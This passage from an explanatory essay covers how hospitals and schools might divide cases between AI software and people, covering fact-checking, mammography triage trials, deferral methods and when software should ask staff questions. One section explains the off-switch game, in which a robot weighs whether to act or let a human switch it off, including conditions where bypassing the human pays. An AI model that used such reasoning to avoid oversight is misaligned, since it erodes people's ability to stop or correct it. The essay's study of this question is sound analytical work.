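People fell short on the confident cases mainly because they trusted themselves too much. In the first stage, 29% of the statements that participants called definitely false were true. The researchers estimate that correcting this overconfidence would have raised accuracy by 1.7 points, and correcting participants' distrust of the AI by only 0.1.

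When the machine is better, people should take fewer cases, and their help adds less accuracy. The researchers ran GPT-5.6 Sol, a leading model in mid-2026, on 5,000 of the statements with web access, and combined its probabilities with the *V*(*x*) they had measured in 2024. The model alone was right 86.4% of the time. Sending people the 13.9% of statements on which they should still do better would raise that to 86.7%, a gain of 0.4 points before rounding. With GPT-4o, people would have taken 45.5% of the same statements and added 2.3 points.

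People would therefore have to check roughly 35 statements to prevent one of the newer model's errors, compared with about 20 for GPT-4o. On most of the statements that Sol would defer to people, they are only slightly better than it is. Letting people decide every case after seeing Sol's estimate would give 83.0%, clearly worse than letting Sol decide alone.

These last figures are calculations, because no new participants saw Sol's estimates. They assume that people would respond to a probability of 0.9 from Sol as they did to one from GPT-4o. Sol's real accuracy is probably higher than measured, because when the researchers checked 20 of its apparent errors, 12 came from a wrong or ambiguous label in the answer key.

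### From fact-checking to clinics and schools

Doctors may make different mistakes from paid amateurs. In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026) had 227 professional radiologists diagnose chest X-rays with and without software's predictions, and with and without the patient's clinical history. They measured accuracy against the judgments of five experienced specialists. The software was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists, yet seeing its predictions did not improve their average performance. Confident predictions improved the radiologists' performance, while uncertain ones made it worse.

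The clinical history did help, so the radiologists had useful information that the software lacked. But they gave the software's predictions too little weight and treated them as independent of their own judgment, although both came largely from the same image. After allowing for the cost of radiologists' time, the researchers concluded that most cases should go either to the software alone or to a radiologist who hasn't seen its prediction. Radiology Business' *Noted scientists urge imaging groups to consider ‘division of labor’* reports that one of the researchers, Pranav Rajpurkar, has joined the cardiologist Eric Topol in urging radiology practices to divide the work this way.

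In both experiments, dividing cases between people and software could work better than having them decide together. When the software deferred a case to a person, seeing its estimate neither harmed nor much helped the fact-checkers, but seeing an unsure prediction made the radiologists perform worse. A hospital should therefore try withholding the prediction in deferred cases before assuming that showing it helps.

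*V*(*x*) could also be much higher in a clinic, where doctors can question the patient, than in a study of written cases or stored images.

Rare conditions need a different cut-off. Fewer than one screening mammogram in 100 shows a cancer, so *x*, the probability of cancer, is below 0.5 for nearly every scan. A rule chosen only to maximise correct answers would clear almost all of them. A screening programme has to treat a missed cancer as far worse than a false alarm, and in practice it may set the cut-off based on workload. The review *Artificial intelligence in breast cancer screening* describes a simulation with a cut-off chosen so that the software would clear about half of all exams.

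Essays are harder to divide this way, because *V*(*x*) could only measure how often one marker agrees with others, and because marks come on a scale. The method can be extended to more than two answers, but the school would then need far more data to measure how markers respond to the probability of every possible mark.

Finally, the measurements go out of date. Once the machine decides the cases it is confident about, the institution no longer sees what people would have done with them, and may never learn whether the machine was right. *To Defer or Not to Defer?* (2026) studies systems that receive human feedback only on the cases they defer and have a limited number of experts to call on. An institution can keep its measurements current by also sending people a random sample of the automated cases, as Texas does with essays.

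### Training the machine to defer, or splitting the case

Computer scientists have also built systems that learn when to hand a case to a person. *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert* (Mozannar and Sontag, 2020) describes how to train a classifier, which gives an answer, together with a rejector, which chooses whether to use that answer or ask the expert. The training examples include the expert's past decisions. If a clinic's doctors reliably notice kidney problems but overlook drug interactions, the classifier can specialise in interactions while the rejector sends the kidney cases to the doctors.

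A rule based only on *x* can't do that, because it treats two requests with the same probability alike even if doctors handle one much better than the other. *MPD²-Router* (2026), a paper on glaucoma screening, likewise argues that a medical system must consider both whether the machine is unsure and whether the person is likely to improve the outcome. It cites CoDoC, an earlier system that chose between an AI model's reading and the usual clinical process, improving accuracy while reducing work.

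Learning to defer can also take people's time into account. *Realizable H-Consistent and Bayes-Consistent Loss Functions for Learning to Defer* (2024) gives each deferral a fixed penalty β for consulting the expert, plus a penalty α if the expert is wrong. β serves much the same purpose as *k* in the clinic's rule.

The weakness of this approach is that it usually assumes experts will behave as they did before, although people adjust when the software changes what they see. In the fact-checking experiment, a forecast based on how people did without an estimate would have predicted that they'd get 61% of the low-probability statements right. They got 73% right when they saw a low estimate.

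Both approaches hand over whole cases. In *When Should Humans Step In?*, Tan, Sagan and colleagues (2026) ask instead which parts of a case a person should judge. They tested the idea on 3,408 papers submitted to a machine-learning conference, trying to predict the average score reviewers gave each one. Language models rated every paper on ten aspects, such as originality, clarity and the strength of the evidence. The researchers then used a formula to choose which aspects to add human judgement on.

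The formula gives priority to an aspect if it matters to the final score and people's ratings of it vary in ways that the AI's ratings don't predict. A large disagreement isn't enough on its own, because a model that rates every paper too high but ranks them as people do can be fixed with a simple correction.

Combining the AI ratings with human ratings of three aspects (evidence, originality and significance) predicted the scores about as well as human ratings of all ten aspects. Even with the weakest of the three language models, the average error was only 0.013 points larger on a ten-point scale. The AI ratings alone had an average error of about 0.70 points, compared with less than 0.50 for the full human ratings.

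Of these methods, this one is the closest to marking an essay. A teacher might judge the argument and the use of evidence while software handles spelling and structure. This division might not save much time, since the teacher still has to read the essay, and Tan and colleagues make no claim about hours saved. They also used a language model to extract the human ratings from old reviews, so their results are probably optimistic.

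Fewer than 4% of reviews mentioned ethics and the ratings barely varied, so the formula never selected it. Tan and colleagues therefore recommend that institutions list aspects that a person must always judge and have people fully review a random sample of cases. In a school, signs in an essay that a pupil is in danger would belong on that list, however rarely they appear.

### Mammograms that no radiologist reads

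A public screening unit in Córdoba, Spain, tested selective automation on 31,301 women in a trial called AITIC. Esperanza Elías-Cabot and colleagues published the results in *Nature Medicine* as *AI-based triage and decision support in mammography and digital tomosynthesis* (2026). Of the women, 17,333 had ordinary digital mammograms and 13,968 had tomosynthesis, which combines X-rays from several angles into a layered image.

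Every exam went through two strategies. In the standard strategy, two radiologists read it without AI. In the AI strategy, software called Transpara scored it from 1 to 10. Exams scoring 1 to 7 counted as normal without anyone looking at them, and two radiologists read the rest with the software's help. Because radiologists also read every exam under the standard strategy, no woman in the trial depended on the software alone.

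OncoDaily's *AI-Based Triage and Decision Support in Mammography and Digital Tomosynthesis* reports that standard reading took two readings per exam, or 62,602 in all. The software cleared 19,917 exams and left 11,384, which took 22,768 readings, 63.6% fewer than standard reading.

| Cancers | Number |
|---|---|
| Found by both strategies | 174 |
| Found only by standard reading | 24 |
| Found only by the AI strategy | 54 |
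| Total | 252 |

Standard reading therefore found 174 + 24 = 198 cancers, or 6.3 per 1,000 women, and the AI strategy found 174 + 54 = 228, or 7.3 per 1,000. That is a gain of 30 cancers, or 15.2% (confidence interval 6.6% to 24.4%).

Clearing exams automatically could not have produced this gain directly, because an exam that nobody reads can't lead to a recall. All 228 cancers were in exams that radiologists read. Radiologists must have found the extra ones because the software helped them, or perhaps because they paid closer attention to a smaller and riskier set of exams. Automatic clearing saved the time, but on its own it could only cause cancers to be missed.

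Of the 24 cancers that only standard reading found, 11 were in exams that the software had cleared and no radiologist read, and the other 13 were in exams that radiologists read with its help and judged normal. The 19,917 unread exams therefore included at least 11 missed cancers, or about 0.55 per 1,000 exams (one in 1,800). The true rate is probably higher, because these 11 are only the cancers that standard readers caught. Any that both strategies missed would appear later, when a woman noticed symptoms, and the trial's design could not compare the strategies on those.

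Radiologists would have to make 39,834 more readings to find those 11 cancers, or about 3,600 per cancer. *How much radiologist time can be saved by implementing AI*, a Norwegian study, gives a range of 30 to 60 seconds per reading, which works out to 30 to 60 hours of work per cancer. Under the AI strategy, radiologists found one cancer in every 100 readings they made. A unit with too few radiologists could probably save more women by using those hours to shorten its waiting list, but a unit with enough radiologists has less reason to leave exams unread.

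The missed cancers were mostly hard to see. ScreenPoint Medical's *New research examines autonomous AI reading of mammograms* (2026) reports that 91% of them, which would be 10 of the 11, were each spotted by only one of the two standard readers. ScreenPoint, which makes Transpara, also compares these 11 with the 54 cancers that radiologists missed without AI. The AI strategy also missed the other 13, so the fair comparison is 24 against 54, which still favours the AI strategy, but by less.

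Nine of the 11 missed cancers were in tomosynthesis exams. The share of reading saved for each type of scan implies that the software cleared about 9,150 tomosynthesis exams and 10,760 ordinary mammograms. That is roughly 1.0 missed cancer per 1,000 unread tomosynthesis exams, compared with 0.2 for ordinary mammograms. The numbers are too small to establish how large the difference is, but a hospital that uses tomosynthesis shouldn't rely on the combined rate. The overall rise in detection came from ordinary mammograms, while detection with tomosynthesis stayed about the same.

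More women also had to come back for further tests, with recalls rising from 4.8% of women to 5.5%, or from about 1,500 to 1,720. The increase of about 220 included 30 more women with cancer and about 190 more without it. The researchers had decided in advance to accept a relative rise of no more than 5%, and the actual rise was 14.8%, so the AI strategy failed that test. Allegretto's *Mammography AI approach finds more breast cancers, reduces workload* wrongly reports that it passed.

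Some of the extra cancers may not have needed to be found. The AI strategy detected 10.1% more invasive cancers but 35% more carcinomas in situ, early growths that have not spread into surrounding tissue and in some women never would. Researchers would need longer follow-up to tell how many women benefited. Transpara's current approvals also cover it only as an aid to a physician, so a hospital could not simply copy the trial.

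### Keeping one reader on every exam

The Swedish MASAI trial took a more cautious approach, in which a radiologist still read every exam. Software sent low-risk mammograms to one radiologist and high-risk ones to two. Between April 2021 and December 2022, the trial randomly assigned 105,915 women to this strategy or to standard double reading. Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026) reported the final results in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*, published in *The Lancet*.

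| | AITIC | MASAI |
|---|---|---|
| Radiologists reading a low-risk exam | None | One |
| Radiologists reading a high-risk exam | Two | Two |
| Reduction in screen reading | 63.6% | 44% |
| Comparison | Both strategies on every woman | Women randomly assigned to one strategy |
| Cancers appearing after an all-clear | Not comparable | 1.55 per 1,000 with AI, 1.76 without |

Random assignment let the researchers compare rates of interval cancers, which appear between one screening and the next. ecancer's *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers* (2026) reports 82 among the 53,043 women in the AI group and 93 among the 52,872 in the other, a 12% lower rate with AI. The trial was designed to show that the AI strategy was not appreciably worse, and The ASCO Post's *Interval Cancer Rate With AI-Supported Mammography Screening* reports that it met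 that standard. The result is encouraging but does not establish that the strategy prevents interval cancers. False-positive rates were similar, at 1.5% with AI and 1.4% without.

MASAI therefore offers better evidence on missed cancers than AITIC does, but it tested a different arrangement. Gommers told ecancer that the study does not support replacing health professionals, because at least one person still has to read each exam.

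The AITIC figures give a rough idea of what that one reader would add. If 10 of the 11 missed cancers were visible to only one of the two standard readers, a single reader would on average have caught about five of them, plus the one that both had seen. That is around six more cancers caught for 19,917 extra readings, which would have cut the saving in readings from 63.6% to about 32%.

Other programmes have used software as the second reader, so that one radiologist and the software each read every exam and people settle the disagreements. *Impact of using artificial intelligence as a second reader in breast screening* (Warren, Venton and colleagues, 2026) tested this on past exams from about 45,600 women at two London centres. Pairs of readers settled the disputed cases as they would in practice. This arrangement was no worse than two human readers on missed cancers or false alarms, and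 it took an estimated 40% less reading time.

The software had also flagged many cancers that were found only later, and the human pairs rejected most of those warnings. Before the pairs intervened, the strategy detected 32.4% of the cancers that appeared between screenings, and afterwards only 8.8%. The pairs overruled 93 correct recalls in all, but they also removed many false alarms, raising the share of healthy women correctly cleared from 88.2% to 96.8%. In 36 of the 84 overruled cases that Warren and colleagues could check, the software had marked the wrong part of the breast, so the pairs had some reason to disbelieve it.

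Settling disagreements also takes time. A larger British study, *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening*, found that using software as the second reader cut the number of initial readings by 46.4% but increased the number of exams needing a further decision by 60.3%. Readers' time fell by 32.1% overall.

Software can also add readings instead of removing them. In the GEMINI study, *Prospective evaluation of artificial intelligence integration into breast cancer screening*, the software flagged 1,345 exams for another look by a senior reader. The readers recalled 55 of those women, and 11 had cancer. This use catches some human mistakes without letting the software clear anyone, but it saves no labour.

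Even a large cut in screen reading may free fewer radiologists than a hospital expects. The Norwegian researchers calculated that halving screen reading would have only a low to moderate effect on radiologists' total workload, because reading is quick and radiologists spend much of their time on other work, such as examining women with symptoms.

*Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography* (Ciurescu, Buciu and colleagues, 2026) pooled 26 studies published up to the end of 2025 and concluded that the evidence supports using software as a second reader and to sort exams, but not to replace the radiologist. The search ended before AITIC and the final MASAI results came out. AITIC somewhat weakens the conclusion for low-risk exams, but it is a single trial of one product at one unit.

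Their other main finding is harder to dismiss. They measured accuracy as the chance that software scores a randomly chosen exam with cancer higher than one without. Accuracy averaged 89%, but they would expect it to fall anywhere from 73% to 96% in a new programme. A hospital therefore can't take its cut-off from the Córdoba trial. It could instead repeat the trial's design on its own patients, with radiologists reading every exam as usual while the software scores them in the background, and then count the cancers among the exams the software would have cleared.

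## Deciding when the machine should ask

A machine can stop partway through a case, ask a person about the one thing it doesn't know and carry on with the answer, instead of handing over the whole case. Renewal software might ask a patient whether her dizziness has gone, or ask a doctor which of two doses in the record is right. Each question takes less time than reading the whole file, but a doctor who answers 200 of them a day is still doing clerical work, only of a different kind.

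### Why an unsure machine should wait

In *Human Compatible* (2019), the computer scientist Stuart Russell argues that people can't write down everything they care about, so a machine should remain unsure of its objective and treat what people do as evidence about it. *The Off-Switch Game* (2016), which Russell wrote with Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, sets out the mathematics behind this idea.

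In their game, a robot is considering an action worth *U* to a human but doesn't know *U*. It can act at once, switch itself off (which is worth zero), or announce its plan and wait. If it waits, the human either lets it go ahead or switches it off.

In a hypothetical example, hospital software could move a patient's appointment to an earlier date. The software estimates a 70% chance that the change is worth 5 to her. It also estimates a 30% chance that the change is worth −5, because she may have arranged childcare for the original date.

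| Choice | Expected value |
|---|---|
| Move the appointment without asking | 0.7 × 5 − 0.3 × 5 = 2 |
| Leave it alone | 0 |
| Propose the move and wait | 0.7 × 5 + 0.3 × 0 = 3.5 |

Waiting is worth 1.5 more than acting, because the patient will refuse in exactly the cases where the move would hurt her. If the human always chooses well, the gain from waiting is

Δ = E[max(*U*, 0)] − max(E[*U*], 0)

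where E stands for the expected value. Δ is never negative, and it is above zero whenever the robot thinks its action could either help or harm. A robot that is certain what people want gains nothing by waiting.

The argument for waiting weakens if the human makes mistakes. If the patient misreads the message and gives the wrong reply 30% of the time, waiting is worth 0.7 × 0.7 × 5 − 0.3 × 0.3 × 5 = 2, which is no better than acting. If she is wrong more often than that, the software does better by acting without waiting for her reply. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues say, for example, that a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool should not offer the toddler an off switch. They worked out the effect of human error only for particular kinds of belief and mistake. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) extends the result to any belief and any pattern of error, and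 shows that the robot's best choice depends on five statistics.

The main objection to applying this game to a hospital or school is that it has no penalty for waiting. With a competent human, the robot should therefore ask permission whenever it has the slightest doubt about an action, and the human would spend the day approving requests. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues do recognise a related problem. When they made the robot less certain than its evidence warranted, it deferred more readily but produced less value, and the loss was greater when it had more actions to choose from. They conclude that a machine needs enough uncertainty to be easy to correct, but not so much that it becomes ineffective.

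A hospital can keep the ability to stop a machine without having the machine ask permission for every decision. Stopping the machine takes staff time only when someone needs to do it, whereas each request for permission takes time even when nothing is wrong.

### Weighing an answer against the cost of asking

Since the 1960s, decision theorists have had a rule for when to ask. The value of information is the expected value of the best decision after getting the answer, minus the expected value of the best decision now. A machine should ask only if that difference outweighs the burden of asking. An answer that couldn't change the decision has no value, even when the machine's uncertainty is high.

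Suppose, in another invented case, that software books follow-up appointments and has to guess whether each patient wants a morning or an afternoon. A wrong guess costs the receptionist four minutes of rebooking. Asking the receptionist, who knows the patients, costs one minute. If the software is 70% confident, guessing costs 0.3 × 4 = 1.2 minutes on average, so it should ask. At 80% confidence, guessing costs 0.2 × 4 = 0.8 minutes, so it should go ahead. In general, it should ask when

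*p* < 1 − *c*/*L*

where *p* is its confidence, *c* the cost of a question and *L* the cost of a wrong guess. Here the dividing line is 75%. Over a shift of 120 bookings, the minutes might add up as follows.

| Software's confidence | Bookings | Minutes if it guesses | Minutes if it asks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 60 | 12 | 60 |
| 80% | 30 | 24 | 30 |
| 70% | 20 | 24 | 20 |
| 50% | 10 | 20 | 10 |
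| Total | 120 | 80 | 120 |

Asking about everything takes 120 minutes of the receptionist's time, more than never asking. Under the rule, the software guesses in the top two rows and asks in the others. It asks 30 questions and takes 66 minutes in total, 14 fewer than guessing every time.

The more harm a wrong guess would do, the more confident the software should be before it acts without asking. If a wrong guess meant that a deaf patient arrived without an interpreter and the clinic lost 40 minutes, the software should ask unless it was more than 97.5% sure, which would mean asking about all 120 bookings. A clinic that sets one confidence threshold for all its software will therefore get too many questions about trivial matters and too few about serious ones.

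In *Value of Information*, Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026) built this rule into language models. The model lists what the user might want and gives each possibility a probability. It then simulates answers to possible questions, estimates how each answer would change its decision, and asks the most valuable question if the gain outweighs the burden of asking. The researchers tested the method on choosing flights, shopping online, and guessing games, including one that involved diagnosing a disease from real conversations between doctors and patients. Without any tuning, it matched or beat the best hand-tuned alternative in 18 of 20 conditions.

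The result supports the rule, but the researchers themselves set the penalty for each question. The method also uses the model's probabilities, so an overconfident model will generate too few questions. A clinic would have to check its software's calibration and measure how long its staff take to answer questions before it could rely on the rule.

### Alerts and the limits of attention

A receptionist who keeps breaking off from a phone call to deal with questions takes longer to answer and makes more mistakes, so the thirtieth question can take up more time than the first. The booking example also leaves this out. If she is wrong one time in ten and the software follows her answer, each question takes an average of 1 + 0.1 × 4 = 1.4 minutes once her mistakes are counted. The dividing line falls from 75% to 65%, so the software should now guess in the 70% cases too.

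Hospitals have long experience of this problem, which they call alert fatigue. Prescribing software warns doctors about allergies, interactions and duplicate drugs, and doctors dismiss most of the warnings. *Overriding of Drug Safety Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry* (van der Sijs, Aarts and colleagues, 2006) reviewed studies in which clinicians overrode between 49% and 96% of alerts.

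Alerts can be useful even when doctors override most of them. Suppose doctors dismiss 90 of every 100 warnings and each warning takes 15 seconds. Doctors then spend 25 minutes on warnings that lead them to change ten orders, which is worthwhile if even one of the original orders would have caused a serious reaction. The bigger problem is that doctors may get into the habit of dismissing warnings and miss the ones that matter.

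In *Effects of Workload, Work Complexity, and Repeated Alerts on Alert Fatigue*, Ancker, Edwards and colleagues (2017) found that primary care clinicians' likelihood of accepting a reminder fell by 30% with each additional reminder in the same visit. At that rate, three extra reminders would leave a clinician about a third as likely to accept any one of them. Clinicians also accepted fewer reminders when more of them were repeats. Visits that set off many reminders probably differ in other ways, so the number of reminders may not explain the whole drop.

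Better alerts help, but perhaps less than their designers hope. In the Kenyan trial, experts judged nearly all the advice in the most serious alerts sound, but clinicians often followed only part of it or none.

Teachers can't stop a lesson to answer questions about 30 pupils, so classroom software tends to use displays they can check when they have a moment. Holstein, McLaren and Aleven (2018), in *Student Learning Benefits of a Mixed-Reality Teacher Awareness Tool*, gave teachers glasses that showed which pupils were struggling with their tutoring software. In an experiment with 286 pupils in 18 classes, pupils learned more when teachers had this information than when they had a simpler display or none. The glasses removed much of the guesswork about whom to help next. The experiment provides no evidence for dashboards that teachers must open after school and clear item by item, which are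 more like the hospital's alerts.

Some organisations change the threshold for asking when staff are short. *When Should AI Agents Ask?* (Wang, Liu and Wang, 2026) mentions the restaurant-booking company OpenTable, whose customer-service agents follow escalation rules that managers can adjust when few people are available. The value-of-information rule supports this, since interruptions are more disruptive on a busy day. On a hospital ward, though, the software would guess most often on the nights when staff are least likely to notice a mistake. A hospital that does this should exempt any decision where a wrong guess could injure someone.

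### How many preferences to ask about

Many questions are about what someone wants, and a person's preferences tend to be related. A patient who wants detailed explanations may also want to see her test results before the appointment. Software that uses such patterns can ask about one preference and guess several others.

In *When to Ask a Question*, Park, Donahue and Raghavan (2026) used a simple model to work out how many questions are worth asking. People belong to one of two groups with opposite tastes on a list of yes-or-no preferences, and each person differs from their group on some of them at random. The software is given how common each pattern of preferences is, but not which group a new user belongs to. Each question burdens the user as much as one correct guess benefits them.

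The best number of questions was often one or none. If the groups are equally large and people rarely depart from their group's tastes, one answer provides most of the information the software needs. If people often depart from those tastes, knowing one preference does little to predict the others, so asking isn't worth the trouble. If one group is much larger, the software may do best on average by asking nothing and treating everyone as a member of the majority.

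That last result is a concern for hospitals. Suppose 90% of patients like to get their test results by text message and 10%, many of them older, want a phone call. Texting everyone gives the best average result, but the same 10% lose out every time. Park and colleagues therefore repeated the analysis with a measure that gives extra weight to the users who do worst. They tested it on data from 5,000 people who had ranked ten kinds of sushi, now counting each question as a loss of 0.3 of a correct guess. Asking four questions gave the best average result. As they gave more weight to the worst-off users, the best number of questions rose to nine and then to all ten.

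But fairness doesn't always require more questions. In the original model, where questions take more effort to answer, the best number falls back to zero when concern for the worst-off is strong enough. Asking about everything would treat all users equally, but the effort of answering would cancel out their gains. Both versions also assume that answering is equally hard for everyone. It is harder for a patient who reads slowly or speaks another language, and the software may also be most likely to get that patient's wishes wrong.

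Bose, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Cold-Start Personalization via Bayesian Adaptive Questioning*, show how much a few well-chosen questions can achieve. Their system first learns from many complete profiles which preferences go together. With a new user, it asks the most revealing question, updates its estimate of the whole profile, and uses that estimate to choose the next question. The tasks included answering medical exam questions, and the preferences concerned how to explain the answer. Each task had 15 possible preferences to ask about, and users typically cared about only two to four, so most questions chosen at random would have been wasted.

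After at most five questions, the system's responses matched users' preferences 80.8% of the time, compared with 68.5% for a system that had learned by trial and error. It also needed 2.5 to 15 times fewer interactions. Bose and colleagues cite another evaluation, in which 29% of leading language models' attempts to find out what users wanted produced a worse match than a generic answer would have.

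Software simulated the users in these tests, and simulated users don't get impatient or change their minds. Relying on common patterns helps the method, but it also means that a patient who doesn't fit them will get confident guesses about things nobody asked her.

### Several machines and one person

One nurse may soon oversee a dozen software agents, each arranging a different patient's discharge. Each question the nurse answers would then delay the others. Wang, Liu and Wang modelled this problem mathematically, with each agent missing one piece of information. An agent can search the records, work on other parts of the task, or ask the one human, who is only sometimes available.

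Some of their results go against common sense. An agent with other work to do should often ask sooner than an idle one, because the answer can arrive while it works. In one of their examples, adding one unit of other work raises the chance that the agent uses the human's time from 50% to 75%. It can also help to let agents withdraw a question after finding the answer themselves, even though this encourages them to ask more. A manager who judges the software by how few questions it asks could therefore choose the wrong product.

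The right order for answering questions also depends on the other questions in the queue. In one of their examples, roughly translated to a ward, agent A has an urgent question about a dose, and there is a 75% chance that the answer is in the records. Agent B has a less urgent question, with a 10% chance that the answer is there. If only these two are waiting, the nurse should answer A first. If agent C joins with a question that only the nurse can answer, she should answer B first and leave A to search, because A will probably find its own answer, which frees her for C.

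Wang and colleagues designed a method that estimates how much each pair of tasks would delay each other and uses this to decide who should ask. Across 864 simulated sets of three or four tasks, its cost was on average 18% to 31% lower than that of three simple rules, such as always asking, or searching once and then asking. Most of that reduction came from choosing sensibly between searching and asking. Its cost was only 1.1% lower than that of a method that made this choice well but ignored the queue, though the difference grew to 12.1% with 48 tasks.

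They also had language models carry out purchasing tasks under each method. When searching was expensive, coordination helped if the human was rarely available and made no difference if the human was always available. But a script played the human, and it always answered correctly, one question at a time. The agents also couldn't act on a guess and fix it later, so the model leaves out the choice that the booking software faces. The model is more useful for deciding the order in which to ask a nurse questions than for deciding how many to ask her.

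### Preferences too important to guess

The value-of-information rule is clear when a mistake would be terrible. If a wrong guess is a thousand times as bad as an hour's conversation, a machine should have the conversation unless it is more than 99.9% sure. One such question is whether a patient wants doctors to try to restart her heart. But by the time doctors need the answer, she may be unable to give it.

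Advance care planning is meant to solve this by having people record their wishes while they still can. But many never do, and others leave a form that doesn't fit what later happens to them. The decision then usually falls to relatives. *Words to Describe What I'm Feeling* (Sim, Quek and colleagues, 2026) cites research in which proxies misstated patients' wishes in about a third of cases.

Sim and colleagues built a prototype agent to make resuscitation decisions on a person's behalf, and asked 15 people in Singapore to train it. Participants told the agent what they valued in daily life, what they wanted from care and how much pain or expense they would accept to live longer. They then worked through five situations, from a treatable infection to the last weeks of a terminal illness. In each one, they made their own choice, saw the agent's recommendation and reasons, and said whether they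 agreed.

The agent's recommendation matched the participant's own first choice in 56 of 75 cases (75%). Participants accepted the recommendation in 65 cases (86.7%), including nine in which it was the opposite of what they had just chosen, so the acceptance rate overstates how well the agent predicted their wishes.

| Agent's recommendation | Cases |
|---|---|
| Same as the person's own choice | 56 |
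| Opposite, and the person accepted it | 9 |
| Opposite, and the person rejected it | 10 |

The agent's reasons may have helped those people see what they really wanted, or the people may have given way to a fluent argument. An unconscious patient can do neither, so the 75% is the relevant figure for her, and even that may be too high. The agent had detailed answers that the same person had given a few minutes earlier, whereas an agent in real use might rely on answers that were ten years old. Even within a single session, nine of the 15 participants changed at least one stated preference.

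Other proposals would not need the patient's answers. In *Use of a Patient Preference Predictor to Help Make Medical Decisions for Incapacitated Patients* (2014), Rid and Wendler suggested surveying many people about the treatment they would want, then predicting an incapacitated patient's wishes from those of similar people. In *A Personalized Patient Preference Predictor* (2024), Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues, including Rid and Wendler, proposed training a language model on the patient's own writing, records and past decisions.

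The case for using a machine to predict a patient's wishes is that somebody has to guess when the patient can't say, and relatives guess badly. They are often frightened and exhausted, and may confuse what the patient would want with what they want themselves. A predictor that was right more often would serve the patient's wishes better and spare the family some of the burden.

One objection is that a prediction from other people's answers doesn't treat the patient as an individual. Sharadin (2018), in *Patient Preference Predictors and the Problem of Naked Statistical Evidence*, compares this problem with the difficulty courts have when the only evidence against someone is statistical. A woman might go without treatment because most women of her age and religion would refuse it. Training the machine on her own words answers part of this objection, but what she wrote at 40 about a dying parent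 may reveal little about what she'd want for herself at 80.

Predictions of what an unconscious patient would want are also hard to check, because nobody can ask the patient whether the machine was right. Researchers can compare the predictions with what healthy people say they would want, but people often come to value a life with illness that they once thought they couldn't bear. Some patients also care more about who decides than about the decision itself. A man who trusts his wife to choose for him may want her to do so even if software would predict his own choice more accurately.

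These objections count strongly against letting a predictor make the decision, but less strongly against showing its output to a family with no other guidance. Even then, the Singapore result is a reason for caution, because relatives may find the machine's reasons as persuasive as the participants did. Prediction is a poor substitute for asking patients who can still speak. One participant said the changing situations brought out "minute nuances" that a multiple-choice form would miss, so the software may be more useful for preparing people for the conversation than for replacing it.

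Schools face a milder version of the same choice. It makes sense to ask a pupil which subjects she wants to continue, even though software could predict her answer from her marks and might usually be right. She can speak for herself, the choice will shape her next two years, and a conversation takes ten minutes.

### Ways of asking less

There are several ways to reduce the number of questions, or the effort that each one takes, and they fail in different ways.

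| Remedy | Works best when | Main risk |
|---|---|---|
| Defaults | Most people want the same thing and a mistake is easy to undo | The same minority gets the wrong result every time |
| Batching | The cases can wait | An urgent question sits in the queue |
| Standing instructions | The same situation keeps coming up | The instruction outlives the reason for it |
| Asking only about irreversible steps | Staff will notice and undo other mistakes | Small steps add up to lasting harm |
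| Learning from past answers | The same person comes back often | The answer goes out of date |

Defaults take the least effort because the machine doesn't have to ask anything, but somebody has to choose them. The people they suit least are also the least likely to know they can change them. A clinic can reduce the harm by telling every patient about the default and making it easy to change, for example by ending each text message with an offer of a phone call.

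Batching reduces the time each question takes. Suppose that of the minute the receptionist spends on a question, 40 seconds go on breaking off from her work and 20 on answering. If the software saves its questions for eleven o'clock, she breaks off once and each answer takes 20 seconds. The dividing line rises from 75% to about 92%, so the software should now ask about the 80% cases as well. It would ask 60 questions instead of 30, but the total time lost over the shift would fall from 66 minutes to about 33. Some patients would wait longer for a booking, which is acceptable for a routine follow-up but not for an urgent scan. People may also stop reading carefully partway down a long list, as happens with careless approval.

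With a standing instruction, a person answers a whole class of questions in advance, as a doctor does when authorising three refills at once. *Beyond Permission Prompts* (Anthropic, 2025) reported good results from a similar arrangement for programmers, in which letting the company's coding agent act freely inside a sealed-off part of the computer cut permission requests by 84% in internal use. Hospitals have few places so well sealed off. An instruction to continue a drug "unless the blood test is abnormal" fails if nobody does the blood test, so each instruction needs an expiry date and a list of the conditions that cancel it.

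A machine could ask staff only about steps that can't be undone, since a mistake they can undo in a minute is rarely worth a question. It wouldn't need to ask about an essay mark, for example, if a teacher can still change it before the pupil sees it. However, steps that are each reversible can together do damage that can't be undone. Postponing one blood test does little harm, but software that postpones it every month for a year may let a patient's kidneys fail.

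When a machine learns from past answers, one question can improve many decisions. In *Learning What to Ask for Tomorrow*, Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2026) give the example of a preference where asking carries a penalty of 0.15 and the answer improves each later task by 0.05, so the question is worth asking for four tasks but not for one. They compared ways of choosing questions on 180 synthetic users with ten tasks each, such as booking travel or arranging meetings.

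| When the software asks | Questions per user | Value of the results | Value after the cost of asking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 0 | 6.29 | 6.29 |
| When the current task justifies it | 2.0 | 6.85 | 6.66 |
| When expected future use justifies it | 3.7 | 7.11 | 6.76 |
| About everything it may ask | 13.5 | 7.26 | 4.92 |

Asking about everything gave the best results but the worst value, as in the booking example. The advantage of planning ahead was small enough to be chance across ten tasks, but it was larger across 20, especially for users whose preferences were worth learning only if used repeatedly. The method still asked too much, since 39% of its questions turned out to be useless. The penalty for asking includes the disclosure of personal information, which a clinic should take seriously too, because stored answers can leak.

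Whichever of these an institution uses, it can make the remaining questions easier to answer. In *Asking Smarter Questions* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026), 12 people chose between pairs of movements by a simulated robot arm carrying a mug of coffee. When the robot first told them what it was unsure about, such as how far to stay from a person, they found the questions easier, reported a lower workload and taught it more successfully. They didn't clearly prefer this version, and some disliked having to concentrate on one thing when they wanted to balance several. A doctor might dislike a prompt that mentions only potassium for the same reason, but "Was the March potassium result taken before or after the dose change?" is much quicker to answer well than "Approve renewal?"

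Stored answers also need updating. A patient who preferred text messages last year may have since lost some of her sight, and software that has learned not to ask her won't detect the change. A clinic could date each answer and ask again at her yearly review, where the question would take a few seconds.

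## Settling whose values the system applies

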